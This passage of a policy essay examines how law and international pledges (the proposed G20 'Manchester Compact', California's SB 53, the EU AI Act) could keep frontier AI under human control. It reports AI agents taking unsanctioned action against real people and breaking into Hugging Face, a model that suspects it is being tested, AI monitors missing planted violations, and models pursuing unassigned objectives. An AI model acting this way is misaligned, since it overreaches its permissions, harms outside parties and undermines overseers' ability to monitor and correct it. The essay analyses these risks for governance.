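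Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues for extending the method anyway. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance and so has a commercial interest in the question, describes a change control plan as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". On this view, the manufacturer only needs to specify in advance which tests any changed model must pass. It could rerun them every night and catch an update that the AI developer never announced. Innolitics also wants the FDA to accept less evidence before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, because a pre-release study covers only one version and one group of patients. The FDA has asked whether it should do this, but Lenz notes that its device centre has been reluctant in practice.

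The argument about tests is persuasive for a product with a narrow purpose. Fixed tests would have caught a worse X-ray model no matter who had changed it. They are less reliable for open-ended conversation, where a new model could pass every test and still give bad advice on something the tests didn't cover.

The case for relying on monitoring is weaker, because monitoring finds errors only after they have affected real patients, and only if someone learns the right answer. A hospital will often discover that a feeding tube was misplaced, but if an app wrongly reassures someone with chest pain who then dies at home, the manufacturer may never hear about it.

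There is also little experience so far. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared a narrow language model function, supervised by clinicians, in December 2025. But MedTech Dive wrote in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Both could be right if the cleared product was not yet on sale, or if the two sources define generative AI devices differently.

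## The pledge to keep humans in control of frontier AI

The maker of a tool that spots misplaced feeding tubes can write down in advance what may change and which tests a new version must pass. Nobody can yet do this for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because developers keep discovering what these models can do after training them. Yet the broadest oversight clause so far applies to these models. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that countries should unite behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

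The pledge has no legal force so far. California and the EU have binding rules for frontier developers, but neither set includes the principle of keeping humans in control.

### Four guardrails for the G20

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

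- *control*: AI "does what we want", and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene;
- *transparency*: developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly;
- *independent verification*: outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- *AI for good*: the public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

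Burnham's main worry is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), leaders would then have until their November 2027 summit to agree the Compact, but Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long to act.

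Even if every member signed, the Compact would probably be soft law. The G20 has no court and no inspectors, and its declarations don't bind companies. Any legal force would have to come from what governments did afterwards.

### What the Institute told the Prime Minister

Burnham was responding to a letter dated 29 November, in which the Institute's directors warned that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model "consistently acts as its developers intend" (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes this sentence and several of the letter's findings.

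The warning applies even though models do roughly what people ask most of the time. Even developers can't fully trace how a model produces its answers, so they can't work out in advance what it will do in a new situation. They have to test it and hope that the tests resemble real use. The Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who used to work at OpenAI and Anthropic, made much the same point to New York City lawmakers in October. Coxon said that leading companies don't know how to stop their systems from pursuing objectives that nobody assigned.

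The letter also covers the pace of change. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the Institute had found the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. This change raised annual growth from nearly threefold to more than fivefold. At the faster rate, the systems in use at the November 2027 summit would be able to complete tasks about five times as long as systems could when Burnham spoke.

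AI companies are also handing more of their own research to AI. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. De Zoete and Burnikell concluded that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, but said they "remain highly uncertain" about this.

### What the control guardrail would require

Suppose an AI company has agents that run 10,000 experiments a day to improve its next model. Under the control guardrail, the company would have to get the agents to do what it wants, notice when they don't, and be able to stop them. An inspector could already check parts of this:

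| What the company must be able to do | What an inspector could check today | What would remain unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Get the agents to do what it wants | How often they break instructions in a large set of tests | Whether they behave the same way outside tests |
| Tell when something is going wrong | How many planted violations the monitors catch | How many real violations the monitors miss |
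| Step in | How long it takes, in an unannounced drill, to stop every agent and cancel its passwords | Whether a more capable system could get round the controls, and whether managers would choose to stop it |

Good test results are limited evidence of an agent's obedience. If the agents broke no rules in 1,000 tests, the true rate of violations could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 30 a day at 10,000 experiments a day. With 100,000 clean tests, the limit would fall to about one violation every three days, but only if the agents behaved at work as they did in the tests. Faisal reports that when the Institute evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested. Testers can't assume that such a model would behave the same way if it thought it was unobserved.

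Failures are hard to notice because people can't realistically review every experiment, just as Grab couldn't have people review every trip allocation. Companies therefore use AI to monitor AI and have people read a small sample, as Anthropic does with its internal agents. But when GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed transcripts with known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of the transcripts. When it could also see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, it missed them in 51%, perhaps because the reasoning made the violations look justified.

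Stopping a system is the easiest part of human control to check. An inspector can order a shutdown, time it and see what is still running. The AI Security Institute had to do this in a real incident in July 2026, when agents in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to the Institute's *Incident Report*, staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. That was a fairly good response, but the agents had already acted before anyone noticed.

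For some models, no one can step in. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers, and the developer can't recall the copies. If G20 countries took "always retain control" literally, they would have to restrict the release of powerful open-weight models, including many from China, a G20 member.

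The guardrail also doesn't specify who "we" are. A criminal who asks an agent to break into a bank wants it to obey, while everyone else wants it to refuse. The guardrail on AI for good partly covers this case. In a harder case, a company might tell its agents to keep working when a government wants them to stop for a safety investigation. Humans would be in control whichever side the agents obeyed, so the principle doesn't determine which side they should obey.

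A company could easily satisfy a weak reading of the principle. Suppose AI systems design, train and test a new model, and the chief executive approves it after reading a two-page summary that another AI wrote. A person has decided that the model should run and can switch it off, so the company could claim that humans retained control. To rule this out, the Compact would need a more specific rule, such as one barring a company from starting to train an AI-designed model until qualified people had examined evidence that didn't come only from AI systems. Such a rule would slow research, which is presumably why a company might prefer the general principle.

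### What the American and Chinese leaders said

Support for keeping AI under human control extends well beyond Britain, and China has had a norm to that effect since 2021. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

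US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

It would be very hard to argue that either country took on a legal duty in Shenzhen. A leader's spoken promise can sometimes bind a state. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but France had promised something specific, and the Court found that it had intended to be bound. Bessent, by contrast, was summarising a conversation between other people. "Military decisions" could include anything from firing a missile to ordering fuel, and "involved"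 could mean approving a decision or hearing about it later.

In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement wasn't a treaty either, but it concerned one specific decision. The 2026 statements cover far more and are vaguer as a result.

### A phrase in a UN preamble

The UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 on AI and human rights without a vote on 6 October 2026. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, Yuval Shany describes it as the Council's first detailed resolution devoted entirely to AI's effects on human rights. He welcomes it but thinks it falls short in several ways.

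"Meaningful human oversight" appears in the preamble, in a list with transparency, accountability and effective remedies. In the 23 operative paragraphs that follow, the Council calls on states, among other things, to consider human rights when writing their own AI rules and to take appropriate measures against harm. These paragraphs are only recommendations, because the Council can't make law for states. The preamble carries even less weight, because it explains the reasons for the recommendations.

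Like other soft law, the phrase could still help a court interpret a national statute. But it is better suited to decisions about individuals, such as the loss of a benefit, than to a company losing track of what its own AI agents are doing.

### The rules that already bind frontier developers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The EU AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which have applied since August 2025. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that breach these duties.

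| | California's SB 53 | EU duties for models with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom it binds | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with stricter duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models; the Act presumes that a model qualifies above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must do | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, report critical safety incidents | Evaluate models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure |
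| Who can enforce it | The state's attorney general | The Commission, through its AI Office |
| What follows a breach | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; the Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model |
| Human control | No direct requirement; large developers must assess and manage the risk of losing it | No direct requirement; providers must assess and mitigate the risk of losing it |

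SB 53 addresses a subject closely related to the pledge. It requires a large developer's framework to cover the risk that a model used internally will evade the company's oversight. The company must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. This matters for recursive self-improvement because a company would probably use a model to build its successor long before it sold the model.

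SB 53 makes companies disclose their plans and follow them, but it sets no minimum level of control, so each company mostly decides what to promise in its framework. Suppose a developer promises to pause training if a model disables its monitoring in more than one test in a thousand. If the model does so in five in a thousand and the developer continues training, the attorney general can sue. If the developer had promised only to "review the results", continuing could be lawful. A developer can also weaken a promise later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

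Its incident reporting rules are also narrower than they look. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, if the deception also shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an agent broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, the incident might fit neither category.

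The EU rules require providers to mitigate the risks they find, not just disclose them. The accompanying Code of Practice treats loss of control as one of four risks that companies must always analyse, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. However, the Code is voluntary, and a company can try to show compliance with the rules in another way.

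The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn from the European market is the closest either law comes to letting a public authority shut a model down. The company could still run the model in a data centre in Texas. The Act's duties also apply less clearly to a model that a company never releases, because they mainly concern models on the EU market. The Act's preamble, however, favours covering every model with systemic risk.

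Both laws stop short of requiring control. If the Institute is right, no developer could prove that it met a literal requirement to keep its model always under human control, so regulators would have to ban frontier models or ignore the rule. *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* (Dhar and Sedoc, 2026) similarly argues that hard guarantees from the technology are practically impossible and that governments should regulate its use and consequences. That approach seems right for models in use, but it is less helpful for research inside AI companies, where the developer is the user and the most serious consequences might be irreversible.

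### Whether general law can reach a failure of control

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

The allegation doesn't depend on any principle of human control. Under general law, such as negligence, a company can be liable for failing to take reasonable care even if the incident falls outside the definitions in a statute like SB 53.

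Foreseeability will probably be the hardest part for the state to prove, because a developer can often truthfully say that nobody predicted what its agents did. But courts usually require only that the defendant foresaw the general kind of accident, so public warnings that no method reliably controls these models help the state's case.

The same warnings could also help the defence. If no known method ensures that a model behaves as intended, a developer might argue that it did everything anyone could have done. The obvious answer is that reasonable care includes stronger barriers, closer monitoring and, if those aren't good enough, not running the system. A court that accepted this answer would create something close to a duty of control, though the duty would concern the developer's precautions and wouldn't guarantee the model's behaviour.

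The lawsuit could take years, or OpenAI could settle and leave the legal question open. Courts also mostly act after harm has happened, which would help little if the harm is as severe as Burnham fears.

### Principles first or binding law first

Burnham told MPs that agreement on international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). There is a decent case for this order, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models and a British statute has limited power over what they do at home. Governments can usually agree on a page of principles faster than on a treaty, and legislators can later put the wording into law. Similarly, SB 53 required frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, which several had already adopted voluntarily.

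But countries don't always agree on principles quickly. In February 2025, Britain and the United States declined to sign a non-binding declaration at the Paris AI summit. The Compact faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting.

The case for binding law first starts from the fact that companies can refuse to share their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the Institute has no legal power to make companies share them and relies on their goodwill. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the Institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. If Britain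 can't be sure of testing a model, it has little basis for telling other countries that people control it.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published twelve days before Burnham's announcement, identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The government has no statutory power to access models, no mandatory incident reporting and no adequate power to halt a model's deployment. Controls on how companies train models and use them internally are also insufficient. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had already called for an AI bill in September. That month the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the business committee's chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", without committing to any of them.

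The strongest point on this side is that a treaty can be as hard to verify as a pledge. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is binding but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after joining it. The Chemical Weapons Convention sends inspectors to check what its members declare. A binding treaty consisting only of the sentence "humans must always retain control over AI" would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, because no inspector could say what counted as a violation.

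The Compact's guardrail on independent verification may matter more than the one on control. If G20 members agreed to let outside experts run unannounced shutdown drills, plant violations to test the monitors and read incident logs, other governments could see who was complying, even without a court. If they agreed only on the principle, a government could sign in good faith while its companies no longer knew what their systems were doing.

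Britain could also require access for the Institute and prompt incident reports now while still negotiating over the rest. The business committee recommends domestic legislation alongside work on an international convention. Some companies might respond by keeping their newest models out of Britain, which would be a real loss for a medium-sized market. But a company can already refuse to let the Institute test its model and still sell it to the public.
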